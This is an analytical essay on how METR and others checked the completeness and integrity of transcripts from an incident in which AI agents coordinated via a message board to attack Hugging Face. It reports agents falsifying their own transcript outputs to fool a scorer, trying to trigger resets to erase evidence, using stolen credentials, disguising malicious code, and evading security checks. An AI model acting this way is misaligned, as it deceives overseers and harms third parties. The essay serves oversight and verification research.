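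OpenAI then repeated the test on a larger scale. It drew 2,000 messages, narrowed them down to about 300 that were very clearly about attacking Hugging Face, and traced 25% of those to an author among the 285 transcripts it had supplied. METR thinks the transcripts covered slightly more of the relevant activity than that, since this search probably missed some authors too, and elsewhere puts the share at roughly 30%.

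On the third visit, METR drew 100 new messages from the period 7–13 July and searched the full set of about 1,300 transcripts. This time it told the AI agent to find the exact point where each message was written, and to try more creative methods if it failed. For 93 of the messages, the agent found the command that posted each one. For six more, it identified a likely author in the dataset but not the command. It found no author for the remaining message.

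### How much a sample of this size can show

Fifteen messages is a very small sample, and a few lucky or unlucky draws could change the result a great deal. A confidence interval shows how much. Suppose that a fraction p of all the messages on the board have a traceable author in the dataset. If an investigator draws n messages at random, the probability of tracing exactly k of them is

P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

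where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k messages out of n. This is the binomial distribution. The exact 95% interval, which statisticians call the Clopper–Pearson interval, leaves out the values of p that would make the observed result very surprising. Its lower end is the value of p at which the chance of tracing k or more messages is only 2.5%. Its upper end is the value at which the chance of tracing k or fewer is only 2.5%. If many investigators drew samples and calculated intervals in this way, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true share.

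| Test | Transcripts searched | Messages traced | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, second visit | About 285 | 3 of 15 | 20% | 4–48% |
| OpenAI's closer search | About 285 | 6 of 15 | 40% | 16–68% |
| OpenAI's replication | About 285 | 25% of about 300 | 25% | 20–30% |
| METR, third visit: exact command found | About 1,300 | 93 of 100 | 93% | 86–97% |
| METR, third visit: author identified | About 1,300 | 99 of 100 | 99% | 94.6–100% |

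In its draft of 7 August, METR warned that it seemed to have a minority of the activity. Its first test barely supported this, since the top of the interval was just under half. OpenAI's closer search weakened the case, because six out of fifteen is compatible with a share of two thirds, and only the 300 messages settled the question.

The sample of 100 on the third visit was large enough to show that the new dataset was far more complete than the old one. It does not quite support METR's conclusion that the agents in its dataset were responsible for "well over 95%" of the relevant activity on the board. The best estimate, 99%, fits that wording, but the interval extends slightly below 95%.

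METR counted about 63,000 ordinary messages and roughly 1,200 agents, or about 50 messages per agent. If the dataset lacked the agents that posted 1% of the messages, about a dozen agents of average activity would be missing, or about 65 at the bottom of the interval. The number could be higher if the missing agents posted rarely, because an agent that posted twice is much less likely to appear in a random sample of messages than one that posted 500 times, and an agent that only read the board can't appear at all.

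The interval also accounts only for random sampling error. If the AI agent credited messages to the wrong authors, a larger sample would contain more of these errors without revealing them.

### Agents in the dataset whose records are incomplete

METR believes that the agents in its final dataset account for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that the dataset captures only "a bit over 90%" of that activity. The figures can differ because METR may have only part of an agent's transcript.

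The messages that METR could trace to an agent but not to a command show how this happens. Three of them appeared on the board after the agent's transcript had ended, by half an hour in one case, two hours in another and about three and a half hours in the last. A background program that the agent had left running posted the last one, so it is possible that the agent itself had stopped by then and its transcript was complete. Two other messages came from a period that a reset had erased from the transcript. The same agent had written both, and it remarked in its chain of thought that it was seeing messages of its own that it did not remember sending. In the remaining cases the search found a likely author, or an agent that had probably written a script that posted the message, and got no further. (METR's breakdown of these six messages adds up to seven, a slip too small to matter here.)

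So 99 of the 100 messages had an author in the dataset, and for 93 of them the dataset also recorded the act of posting. The higher figure is the right one for counting how many agents took part, since a transcript with a gap still shows that the agent existed and usually what it was working on. The lower figure is more relevant to whether any agent did a particular thing, because the agent might have done it during the gap.

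METR thinks that most of its transcripts are missing a small amount of activity, and that an unknown fraction end too early. The ones that end early leave out whatever the agent did last, including any final attempt to submit its work.

Some findings in METR's report do not rest on the full dataset. The team searched all 1,300 transcripts for agents evading automated security checks but did not have time to read much of the resulting analysis, so it included some anecdotes from its earlier search of 285 transcripts. METR acknowledges that results it could not reproduce with the full dataset may omit relevant events.

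### What the tracing test could not detect

The test starts from messages on one board, but agents had other ways to communicate. In Artifactory, they created entries in at least one other storage area, wrote in the "property" fields attached to stored items, and requested discussion pages with made-up names, which Artifactory then kept where others could read them. The first active message board of these test runs used this last method and was running about five hours before the main one. Agents also exchanged files outside Artifactory, through an external service and datasets on Hugging Face.

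OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication within Artifactory. METR found this consistent with what it had seen but did not investigate it carefully. METR's searches of its transcripts suggested that channels outside Artifactory carried a small minority of the relevant communication.

This is circular because OpenAI had selected nearly all of those transcripts for mentioning the main board. If a group of agents had used only some other channel, the simple rule would have missed them, and METR could not have sampled their messages from the board. The roughly 100 transcripts that came only from OpenAI's earlier selection reduce this risk somewhat, because OpenAI had searched for signs of the attack as well as for the board. But tens of thousands of agents ran in these tests, and METR saw the transcripts of about 1,300.

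The list of known channels may not be complete either. METR searched specifically for communication outside the main board but did not find the use of property fields. A separate search for agents that had tried to delete or change messages uncovered it by accident.

METR also had to decide which entries in OpenAI's copy of the storage area counted as messages. It received only the entries that began with "zz". It examined the rest, more than 90% of the total, with an OpenAI researcher and concluded that they did not look like deliberate communication. Judging from a random sample drawn by an AI model, however, over 90% of these remaining entries were related to cheating on cyber tasks. Most seemed to be left over from agents trying to reach web addresses related to the tests or to send and receive data through Artifactory.

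METR's sample also could not include any message that an agent had deleted before OpenAI copied the board. OpenAI says agents already had administrator permissions on the machines that ran Artifactory by then, so they could probably delete or edit messages. METR searched its transcripts for deletion attempts and found some, but none had succeeded. It thinks deletions are unlikely to have changed the board materially, partly because agents had little reason to delete anything, but it had no transcripts from the days when agents had the most power to do so.

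An investigator could also run the test in reverse, starting from commands in the transcripts that appear to have posted a message and checking whether each message is still on the board. METR built a database of messages from the transcripts, but did so to sort them by topic. It contained about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages, many more than were on the board. METR attributes the excess to duplicates and, more often, to messages that agents tried and failed to post, for instance because they were too long. That is plausible, but messages that were posted and later deleted would also add to the excess, and an investigator would have to check individual messages to distinguish them from duplicates and failed posts.

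The test covers only 7 to 13 July, the days from which METR drew messages, so it provides no information about the weeks before or the days after.

Both records came from OpenAI, so the company could in principle have hidden an agent by removing both its transcript and its messages. This would have been difficult, because METR had the full copy of the board by the end of July and spent its second visit studying it, before OpenAI supplied the larger set of transcripts. Agents also addressed one another by name, so replies to a missing agent would have remained. The test is therefore good evidence against careless omissions and fairly good evidence against deliberate ones, but only for agents that wrote on the main board.

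### The transcripts Anthropic missed

Nobody outside Anthropic tested whether its July review was complete. The company identified three incidents within a day of starting the review. The exact figure it gave, 141,006 runs, is reassuring but includes only the runs that Anthropic had recognised as belonging in the review.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) explains how the review missed the transcripts that contained the fourth incident. The company had relied on a search by AI agents, which it calls an "agentic search", because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The fourth incident was from January, but the July announcement had dated the earliest incidents to April.

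Anthropic discovered the gap while assembling transcripts for METR, before METR's investigation had properly begun. A company handing over records has to decide which ones to include, and this can expose omissions that its own review missed. That is a benefit of inviting outsiders in, though here it depended on someone at Anthropic noticing the discrepancy and on the company disclosing it.

Anthropic's second search covered about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as the first. It included everything from the company's Frontier Red Team, as well as training environments, logs from the subordinate agents that a model can launch, and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, to Claude. Anthropic reports that the search found the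 four known incidents again and nothing new of similar severity.

Finding the four known incidents again is a useful check, but four is a small sample. A search that detects only 70% of such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time. The exact 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 40% to 100%. Anthropic also knew what these four incidents looked like when it designed the search, which may have made them easier to find than an unfamiliar kind of incident.

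The larger number also doesn't remove the problem that caused the first failure. Anthropic again decided which transcripts to include, and it describes them as covering "many" of the non-cyber evaluations, not all. The initial scan could flag only transcripts that showed signs of internet access. A counterpart to METR's tracing test would start from a different record, such as the network logs of the machines that ran the evaluations, and look for the transcript that matches each outside connection. Any connection without a transcript would suggest a gap in the transcripts. In July, Anthropic acknowledged that it and the partner that built the evaluations could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

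### How little a clean random sample shows about rare events

An outsider who doubts a search of the transcripts might ask to read a random sample of them. Sampling works well for common things: a hundred messages were enough to distinguish a dataset that covered a quarter of the activity from one that covered nearly all of it. But incidents are rare, so a random sample can easily miss them.

If a fraction p of all transcripts contain an incident, the chance that a random sample of n contains none is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a sample free of incidents is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For all but very small samples, that value is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. An auditor who reads 300 random transcripts and finds no incident can say with 95% confidence that the rate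 is below about 1%.

One percent of a large collection is still many transcripts. The table applies the rule to a collection the size of the one in Anthropic's July review.

| Random transcripts read, with no incident found | Upper limit on the rate | Incident runs that could remain among 141,006 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | About 4,200 |
| 300 | 1% | About 1,400 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 140 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 14 |

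The three incidents that Anthropic reported in July involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. An auditor who read 300 runs at random would have had about a 1.3% chance of coming across any of the six. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor would have had to read about 55,000. The malicious software package came from a single run, so an auditor sampling at random would have had to read 95% of all the runs to have a 95% chance of including that one.

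The same arithmetic limits what METR's tracing test can show. Even if METR had traced all 100 of its messages to agents in the dataset, agents outside it could still have written up to 3% of the board. A gap that small would hardly affect an estimate of how many agents took part, but the missing agents could include one that did something much worse than the others.

When someone reports a clean result without the sample size, readers can't calculate an upper limit on the incident rate. At the end of August, for example, METR (2026) wrote that it had done an initial scan of its evaluations and currently had no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and it promised a more detailed update. This is reasonable as a preliminary notice, but readers would need the number of runs, and some idea of how well the scan detects an incident, to use it as evidence about how common such incidents are.

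For rare events, then, investigators have little choice but to search everything with an automated filter, as Anthropic did in its second review. Random samples can still help check the filter, but they have the same limit. Anthropic's initial scan set aside about 472 million transcripts. If an auditor read 3,000 of these at random and found no incident, the filter could still have missed up to about 470,000, by the rule of three.

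An outsider with limited time may therefore learn more by examining how the company assembled the collection, the step at which Anthropic's first review failed. That requires access to the company's systems as well as the files it supplies. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received similar access in October, with company hardware and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. This may let them run a search themselves and compare the results with the files the company gave them.

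## Checking whether the records are genuine

A record has integrity if it has not changed since it was made. An investigator with a nearly complete set of transcripts still has to check whether they have integrity and whether they were accurate to begin with. In the Hugging Face case, the agents could have falsified the records, OpenAI could have altered them or withheld parts, and the computers that ran the agents could have lost some of them. A check that catches one of these problems may miss another, and a gap in a transcript looks much the same whatever caused it.

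### Results that the agents falsified

METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its dataset, in which an agent had falsified the result of one of its own actions. In one, an agent ran a command that should have printed REAL, but the transcript shows SPOOFTEST. All the cases METR found were small tests of this kind and easy to recognise.

The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, which they expected to read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated. They got this idea from the paper that describes the benchmark, but OpenAI had not set up any such check. Agents will have the same motive wherever they expect someone to judge them by their transcripts.

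The agents' methods of falsifying records improved quickly. By the end of 9 July, the day after the main message board started, at least 30 agents had falsified a result, but they could only add text to the real output. Two days later, agents could make a transcript show a fake but ordinary-looking command and result while a different command ran.

The count of 96 is probably too low. METR used an AI model to search for tampering, but it missed several cases that the team found by other means, including one by the agent that had founded the main message board. An earlier search for deception had found none of the falsified results. Much of the tampering happened in background programs, which the model had trouble following, and some may have occurred during gaps in the transcripts. The known cases were also easy to spot because the agents were only testing. An agent that used the same technique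 to produce plausible results could have left a transcript that looked normal.

METR doubts that tampering that erases all evidence of itself happened on a large scale. The tests it saw fell far short of this, and it would have expected to find some attempts in between. It also saw no message on the board announcing such a success, though it did not look thoroughly. The technique also had limits that help an investigator. An agent had to prepare for it with steps that appeared in its transcript, and could not use it to receive information that the transcript lacked.

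The agents also seem not to have tampered with their chains of thought. METR searched for agents planning to manipulate their reasoning to fool the scorer and found none. In the examples METR quotes, agents that had faked a result then wrote about it in their reasoning. For now, the reasoning is a useful check on the results, but it would stop being one if agents came to expect the scorer to read it.

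Many agents tried to alter the record of their past actions by editing or deleting logs they found in their own working environments. This did not affect METR's transcripts, which a separate mechanism had recorded. Keeping the transcripts outside those environments probably did more to protect the evidence than anything an investigator could have done afterwards.

### What OpenAI's assurance is worth

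OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed no evidence of redaction. The attestation is a company's statement about its own files, so its value depends on who made it and what they had checked. METR's observation adds less than it seems to, because some redactions would be hard to notice. A careless cut would leave traces, such as reasoning that refers to a missing result, but a developer could remove a whole stretch from the middle or end of a transcript, which would look like a reset or an early cut-off.

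METR could test the attestation only indirectly. In its tracing test, it matched 93 of 100 messages to the exact commands that posted them, and it would have matched fewer if OpenAI had cut many passages in which agents posted to the board. The test would not have detected the removal of passages in which agents did something else, such as breaking into another company's server.

The period before 7 July is a bigger worry. On 6 July OpenAI replaced the compromised installation of Artifactory with a fresh one, and it told METR that this had erased all the messages on the earlier board. METR saw only one transcript from before that date. It came from the agent that OpenAI believed had been the first to gain administrator access, on 26 June. METR saw no message-board activity from the ten days after that access. OpenAI attested that METR was not missing any critical steps related to the incident.

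During those ten days, up to 4 July, agents used their administrator access to run commands on Artifactory and shared credentials and results on the message board, according to OpenAI's own technical report. OpenAI also reports that it preserved the compromised installation's storage when it took the installation offline on 5 July, so a copy of the old messages may still exist. An investigator with a wider mandate could ask for the storage and check the attestation directly.

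OpenAI's emergency response also changed the evidence. In the first hours of 20 July, its staff disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI also reimaged the machines it knew to be compromised, replacing their contents with a clean copy of the software, and began rebuilding the whole cluster. A company has to take steps like these to stop an attack, but reimaging a machine normally destroys whatever the attacker left on it. OpenAI reports that it preserved the files agents had stored on an outside service when it removed them from public view. An investigator would want to know whether it also copied the compromised machines' disks before reimaging them.

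### Activity lost in resets

METR estimates that 3–4% of the agents' activity was lost to resets, but that figure is an average. According to METR, the resets came in waves, with one late on 9 July and two larger ones late on 10 July and early on 11 July. The attack on Hugging Face began before dawn on 11 July, so the transcripts may be least complete around the hours that matter most. Readers cannot tell how much is missing from those hours without the redacted counts.

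A reset also returned the agent's memory to an earlier state, while any messages it had posted stayed on the board. The agent's later reasoning can't show what happened between that earlier state and the reset, so an investigator has to rely on records kept elsewhere.

The agents created one such record themselves. To track resets, one of them set up a program that posted regular signals to the message board. When the signals stopped, a reset had probably occurred. METR counted about 1,500 automated messages for tracking resets up to 13 July.

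Some of the losses may not have been accidental. Agents repeatedly tried to trigger resets, and one considered doing so to wipe evidence from its transcript. METR saw no sign that any attempt succeeded. It bases its confidence mainly on the agents' long history of failed attempts, because a successful one could have erased its own record. METR also found weak circumstantial evidence that some resets resulted from agents' experiments with falsifying results.

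### Why the date of copying matters

OpenAI's copy of the message board, made on 20 July, reflects any earlier tampering, so it matters who could have changed the board before then.

METR was concerned about changes made on 19 July, but OpenAI's account suggests that agents may have been able to alter the board for about a week before OpenAI copied it. On 13 July, agents ran their own code on the new Artifactory installation and obtained the key that it used to sign administrator credentials. With that key, an agent could issue itself new credentials at any time. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model issued themselves credentials this way, using material that earlier agents had left in the shared storage.

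The transcripts can expose some changes to the board, because they contain the text of messages that agents wrote and read before 13 July. If an agent had reworded one of those messages on 19 July, the board would no longer match the transcripts. Deletions are harder to detect, because agents also failed to post many messages, so a message missing from the board may never have been there. If OpenAI had copied the board every day from 8 July, an investigator could have compared the copies to see when an entry changed or disappeared.

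### Working out when things happened

Investigators need to know when events happened, if only to establish which agent proposed something and which ones copied it. METR's transcripts came with approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not feasibly reconstruct these within the available time and computing power, so METR estimated them itself. Its method is a good model for cross-checking one record against another.

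Agents often learned the real time while they worked. An agent might ask its computer for the date, or receive a web page stamped with the time at which a server had sent it. (Many agents saw such stamps only because they had internet access that OpenAI had not meant to give them.) An AI agent working for METR wrote a program to find these moments and to discard any that conflicted with the order of the transcript. METR then filled in the times between them by linear interpolation, which treats every entry as equally long. If an agent saw the time T(a) at entry a and T(b) at entry b, the estimate for an entry i between them is

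T(i) = T(a) + (T(b) − T(a)) × (i − a) / (b − a)

Suppose an agent saw that it was 14:00 at entry 200 and 14:10 at entry 220. The method would date entry 205 to 14:02:30. But if the agent had spent the first eight minutes waiting for a single command to finish, entry 205 would have come at about 14:08:25, and the estimate would be almost six minutes too early.

METR tested the method by hiding one known time and predicting it from the others, repeating this about 139,000 times. The median error was about 12 seconds. Nine out of ten predictions were within about a minute, and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off, but the fifth worst only about 20 minutes.

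This test makes the method look more accurate than it is, as METR acknowledges, because the known times come in clusters. An agent might check the clock three times in one minute and then not again for two hours. If METR hides the middle of those three checks, its time is easy to estimate because there is a known time a few seconds away on each side. The two-hour gap contains no known time to hide, so the test can't measure the estimates there, which are likely to be the worst. METR also ran the test only where there was a known time on both sides, so it did not properly cover the beginnings and ends of transcripts.

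Another weakness of the test is that the hidden times came from the same kinds of source as the times used to predict them. If the clock on an agent's computer were an hour slow, all the times it recorded would be wrong but would still agree with one another.

METR therefore sampled 20 actions, ten with known times and ten whose times it had interpolated between known ones, and asked OpenAI for the correct times. The known times were accurate to within seconds, and the interpolated times to within a few minutes. OpenAI could not have picked actions that happened to fit, because METR chose them. It would also have struggled to invent convincing answers unless it had seen METR's estimates.

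Still, ten interpolated times is a small sample. If 26% of such estimates were off by more than a few minutes, a sample of ten would have about a 5% chance of including no such errors. METR expects that most of its times are close but that some, in sparse stretches or near the ends of transcripts, may be wrong by hours.

Errors of that size could change the account of how the tampering began. One agent published the first method of falsifying results that others widely adopted, but at least three agents seem to have falsified results slightly earlier. METR suggests that their methods may have spread less because they were not as well packaged, or that its timestamps may be inaccurate. Another case appeared to predate the message board. METR now thinks the transcript was out of order, the estimated time was far off, or the agent had not falsified anything.

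### Chain of custody, and the samples from Parchin

A chain of custody is a continuous record of who held a piece of evidence, when, and what they did with it. Police keep one by sealing an object in a labelled bag and signing for it whenever it changes hands. For a computer file, the equivalent is a note of who copied it, from which machine and with what command, and a way to check later that the file hasn't changed.

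In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI had custody of the records at nearly every step. Its machines recorded the transcripts, and its staff searched for them, exported them and gave METR access to them on OpenAI's premises. METR received the full copy of the message board eleven days after it was made. METR reports the date of that copy and the rule used to select the larger set of transcripts, but it learned both from OpenAI.

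Outsiders can strengthen a chain like this by watching the company collect the evidence. Nuclear inspectors have used a similar arrangement, which caused a public dispute in 2015.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects countries' nuclear activities to check that they are peaceful. It had information that in 2000, at the Parchin military complex, Iran had installed a large cylinder that could have contained explosive tests relevant to a nuclear weapon. The agency first asked to see the location in February 2012. According to the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015), satellite images taken after that request appeared to show that Iran had covered the main building, replaced parts of its walls and roof, demolished five other structures and scraped the ground over a wide area.

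In 2015 Iran agreed to let the IAEA see the building and have samples taken there, to be tested for traces of past activity. Diplomats said Iran had insisted on taking the samples itself as a condition of any inspection at Parchin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UN agency* (2015). The agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, confirmed in *IAEA Director General Amano's Remarks to the Press on Visit to Iran* that Iranians had taken the samples. The Institute for Science and International Security's *IAEA Visit to the Parchin Site* adds that they did so under the direction of agency inspectors who were not physically present. This raised the question of how the IAEA could vouch for the samples.

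The agency replied that it had controlled the procedure. Its deputy director general, Tero Varjoranta, told reporters that the IAEA had agreed where the samples would come from, that video and still cameras had recorded the work, and that GPS had tracked it. The Los Angeles Times also reported him as saying that inspected countries had taken their own samples in more than 40 earlier cases. According to the Financial Tribune, an Iranian newspaper, Amano said that the agency had been responsible for the process and had monitored it. The IAEA's final assessment states that the agency maintained the chain of custody and made sure the samples came from the right location, but its account of the sampling does not mention who took the samples.

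The results are some evidence that the arrangement worked, because the swipe samples Iranians took did not support Iran's own explanation. Iran said the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives, but the IAEA did not detect the explosive compounds or precursors that would have indicated such long-term storage.

But the cameras and GPS could protect the samples only once they were taken. By then, more than three and a half years had passed since the agency's first request. The IAEA concluded that Iran's work at the site had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify what had happened there. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Environmental sampling in Iran* (2016) treats sampling at Parchin and access to the site as separate but related issues. The distinction matters because a sample can be authentic even if the building it came from has changed greatly.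 An exact copy of a log has the same weakness if someone could have altered the log before it was copied.

### Committing to a record before anyone needs it

Cryptography offers a partial solution, but only if the developer starts using it before the incident. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any length into a 32-byte string called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash.

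A developer could hash each transcript as soon as the run ended and send the hash to an outsider, a technique called cryptographic commitment. The hash discloses almost nothing about the transcript, so sending it raises few concerns about trade secrets. Someone could guess the contents of a very short record and check the guess against the hash, but the developer can prevent this by adding random characters before hashing. If the outsider later obtains the transcript, they can hash it and compare the two hashes. A match shows that nobody has changed the transcript since the developer sent the hash.

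A log that keeps growing needs something more. One method is to calculate each entry's hash from the entry together with the previous hash:

h(n) = H(h(n − 1), entry n)

Here H is the hash function. If someone alters the third entry, every hash from the third onwards changes, and anyone who kept a later hash can detect the alteration. This makes the log append-only, meaning nobody can rewrite or delete old entries without being caught. Checking one old entry, however, requires recalculating the chain from that entry to the end.

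A Merkle tree makes such checks much shorter. Take a log of eight records. The developer hashes each record, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four hashes. Doing the same again gives two, and once more gives a single hash at the top, called the root. The developer sends only the root to an outsider. To prove later that record 3 was in the log, it supplies the record and three other hashes, and the outsider works upwards:

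| Step | The outsider calculates | Hash supplied by the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The hash of record 3 | None |
| 2 | The hash covering records 3 and 4 | Record 4 |
| 3 | The hash covering records 1 to 4 | Records 1 and 2 |
| 4 | The root | Records 5 to 8 |

If the result matches the root the outsider already holds, record 3 is genuine in the sense that it was in the log in exactly this form when the developer sent the root. The outsider does not need to see the other seven records to check this.

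The proof grows slowly as the log gets longer. A proof for a log of eight records needs three hashes because 2³ = 8. For the 1.2 million entries on the agents' message board, it would need about 21, since 2²⁰ is just over a million and 2²¹ is just over two million. At 32 bytes each, those hashes would take up 672 bytes. Even the 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's second review would need only 29 hashes. Storing every hash in the tree for the message board would take about 77 megabytes, a trivial amount for an AI company. Public logs that help browsers detect fraudulent website certificates already use Merkle trees.

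If OpenAI had sent an outsider a new root every hour from 8 July, METR could have checked whether every message committed by 13 July was still on the board, unaltered, when OpenAI copied it a week later. A single hash of the finished copy, sent on 20 July, would have been less useful. It would have let METR check for changes to the copy during the eleven days before METR received it, but not for changes agents made to the board before OpenAI copied it.

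None of this would have exposed the 96 falsified transcripts. The recording system stored the word SPOOFTEST because it had received that result, and a hash would have preserved the false result as reliably as a true one. Outsiders also can't tell from a commitment whether the developer logged everything, because a run that never entered the log leaves no gap in the tree. They could reduce this risk if the system that launches agents numbered every run and committed to the list of numbers separately, so that a run without a transcript would stand out. A developer could also keep two versions of the log and send different roots to different outsiders, so they would need to compare the roots they receive.

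Any agent could post to the board under any name, and on 13 July one admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. Some agents then began, on their own initiative, to add digital signatures, which let a reader check that a message came from the holder of a particular secret key and that nobody had altered it since. METR found that 19 agents had published keys by the end of that day and had signed 429 messages, less than 1% of the ordinary messages on the board. An AI agent working for METR checked that the signatures were valid. However, the agents had published their keys on the same board, so anyone able to rewrite the board could have substituted a new key and signed altered messages with it. The agents also did not always check signatures. One noticed that a message was signed, wondered whether to verify the signature, and acted on the message without doing so.

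Some chips can provide evidence about the program that produced a log, a feature called hardware attestation. The chip hashes a program as it loads and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. An outsider can check the signature to confirm that a genuine chip loaded a known version of the logging program. This would make it harder for a developer to substitute a version that skipped certain entries. But the signature covers only the machines that used the program, and the outsider has to trust both the manufacturer and the chip's resistance to attack by the company that owns it. Attestation also would not prevent an agent from falsifying a result before it reached the logging program, as the agents in the Hugging Face case did.

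## Using AI to read what people cannot

Even when investigators receive complete and genuine transcripts, they may not have time to read them. METR's team of three had six days and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. OpenAI redacted the exact lengths, but if the average was only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for each transcript and 65,000 hours for all of them. Three people reading twelve hours a day would need about five years.

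The team therefore left most of the reading to AI agents, which METR calls analysis agents. They searched the transcripts for patterns, often by directing large hierarchies of other agents, and picked out a small number of passages for people to read. They also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow, so the team could not fully check the agents' work either.

### Why the reader was a model from the incident

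The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. About one in ten of the transcripts they assessed came from agents running on the same model.

METR probably used OpenAI's model Sol for practical reasons. OpenAI supplied free credits and a version without the filters that block hacking material. METR does not discuss whether it could have used another company's model. The obvious way to do so would have sent a competitor the agents' raw reasoning, which was the material OpenAI guarded most closely. Anthropic also used its own model in its review, when it had Claude read the 9.2 million transcripts that its first scan had flagged.

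OpenAI also limited how fast Sol could read for the team, to 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit, 180 million on the second and 400 million on the third. If the transcripts averaged one million tokens, reading them all twelve times would take six and a half hours at the first limit and 39 minutes at the last. The real transcripts were probably several times longer, so twelve readings at the first limit would take more than a day. In the early stages, the team often saved time by searching random samples of 10 to 30 transcripts.

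### How the sweeps worked

In a classifier sweep, an AI model reads every transcript and flags those that show a specified behaviour. METR ran twelve sweeps over its full dataset. It had developed eight on its second visit and added four on the third.

Sol read each transcript one context window at a time, a stretch of text short enough for the model to take in at once. For each window, it listed the entries that best showed the behaviour, if there were any. It explained what was happening in each one, assigned a subcategory where one applied, and rated it from 1 to 5 for importance or interest, with a justification. METR had developed the rating scale with AI assistance.

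An analysis agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, including some from each subcategory. It could go back to the transcripts, or have a subordinate agent read one in full and answer questions about it. It then wrote a document on how common the behaviour was and described the most noteworthy examples. The human researchers worked mainly from these documents, but also read many messages from the board and parts of many transcripts. Analysis agents had chosen most of those parts, while others were chosen at random or pointed out by OpenAI's researchers.

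| Behaviour the sweep looked for | What METR reported |
|---|---|
| Attacking Hugging Face | About 700 agents took part |
| Communicating outside the main board | Several other channels |
| Deleting or changing messages | Some attempts, none successful |
| Hacking others as a step towards Hugging Face | No major target apart from OpenAI, on a quick reading |
| Large joint projects | Little time to read the analysis |
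| Team structures and coordination | Little time to read the analysis |
| Helping other agents for no clear benefit | Many examples |
| Deceiving humans | A few examples, such as innocuous descriptions of malicious code |
| Evading automated security checks | Little time to read the final analysis; anecdotes from an earlier version |
| Tampering with transcripts | Many attempts; follow-up work found at least 96 transcripts with falsified results |
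| Manipulating the chain of thought | No examples |
| Alerting humans | Three to six agents considered it, none did it |

The team had little time to review the results of three sweeps and only skimmed those of a fourth, so Sol may have flagged something important that no person saw. An entry that Sol wrongly rated 1 was also unlikely to reach a human reader.

Some of METR's published graphs also relied on Sol's ratings. In a separate exercise, Sol rated from 1 to 5 how much each message on the board had changed the behaviour of the agent that read it. METR squared these ratings to show which projects had the most influence, so a message rated 5 counted as 25 and one rated 3 counted as 9. If Sol tended to overrate one kind of message by a point or two, that kind would look far more influential than it was.

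### Errors that METR caught

An analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early draft of one figure, and the team did not notice for some time. Another agent reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. A third searched the transcripts for anything interesting and found some real conflicts between agents, but many of its claims did not hold up.

GPT-5.6 Terra, another OpenAI model, sorted the messages by project. It could not reliably distinguish attempts to falsify transcripts from attempts to trick the scorer directly, so METR merged the two categories in its graphs. The team did this work at the last minute and never checked what context Terra had received with each message.

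METR expects it missed other errors. It thinks a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors it found. Changing the analysis agents' instructions helped somewhat.

Random mistakes of this kind may partly cancel out across a thousand transcripts, but a consistent bias will not. METR found that Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project, with the label "isolated diagnostics". The analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When METR asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning. It argued that the agents on the message board had approved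 the submission and that, for all the submitting agent knew, the project's owner might have approved it too.

The board's approval meant only that other participants in the attack had agreed to it, which a human investigator would hardly treat as an excuse. METR worries that its anecdotes may portray the agents' reasoning and deception too charitably, or make their coordination look more impressive than it was. The first concern is directly relevant to its finding that agents rarely tried to evade detection by humans.

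METR's earlier *June 2026 progress report* (2026) pointed to a similar weakness in agents inside AI companies. They could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but performed significantly worse when they needed strategic judgement or had to model an adversary. Reading the transcript of an agent that is trying to fool someone requires both skills.

### What counts as a case

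The sweep for agents that considered alerting humans produced ten hits, and METR judged that three to six of them were real.

If each of Sol's ten hits came from a different transcript, it wrongly flagged between four and seven of roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 0.3–0.5%. Real cases were so rare that even this low rate produced about as many false hits as true ones. People could easily reread the ten passages and discard the false hits. The number of cases Sol missed cannot be determined from those hits, because people could not reread everything it had left unflagged.

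METR's range of three to six also reflects uncertainty about whether a passing thought counts as "considering", which is a matter of definition that better reading would not settle. One agent wondered whether to report some exposed credentials and immediately decided that this was not its task. Another noted that it had found evidence of a massive security breach, asked itself whether it could notify someone, and concluded that there was no user to tell.

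Definitions can change a large estimate just as much. METR reports that at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but some of its earlier estimates were around 50% because they used looser criteria and included other ways of tampering with the scorer. METR thinks the final sweep interpreted the behaviour too narrowly, so 20% is probably too low even under the stricter definition. An outsider comparing two companies' incidents would need to see each classifier's instructions as well as the percentages.

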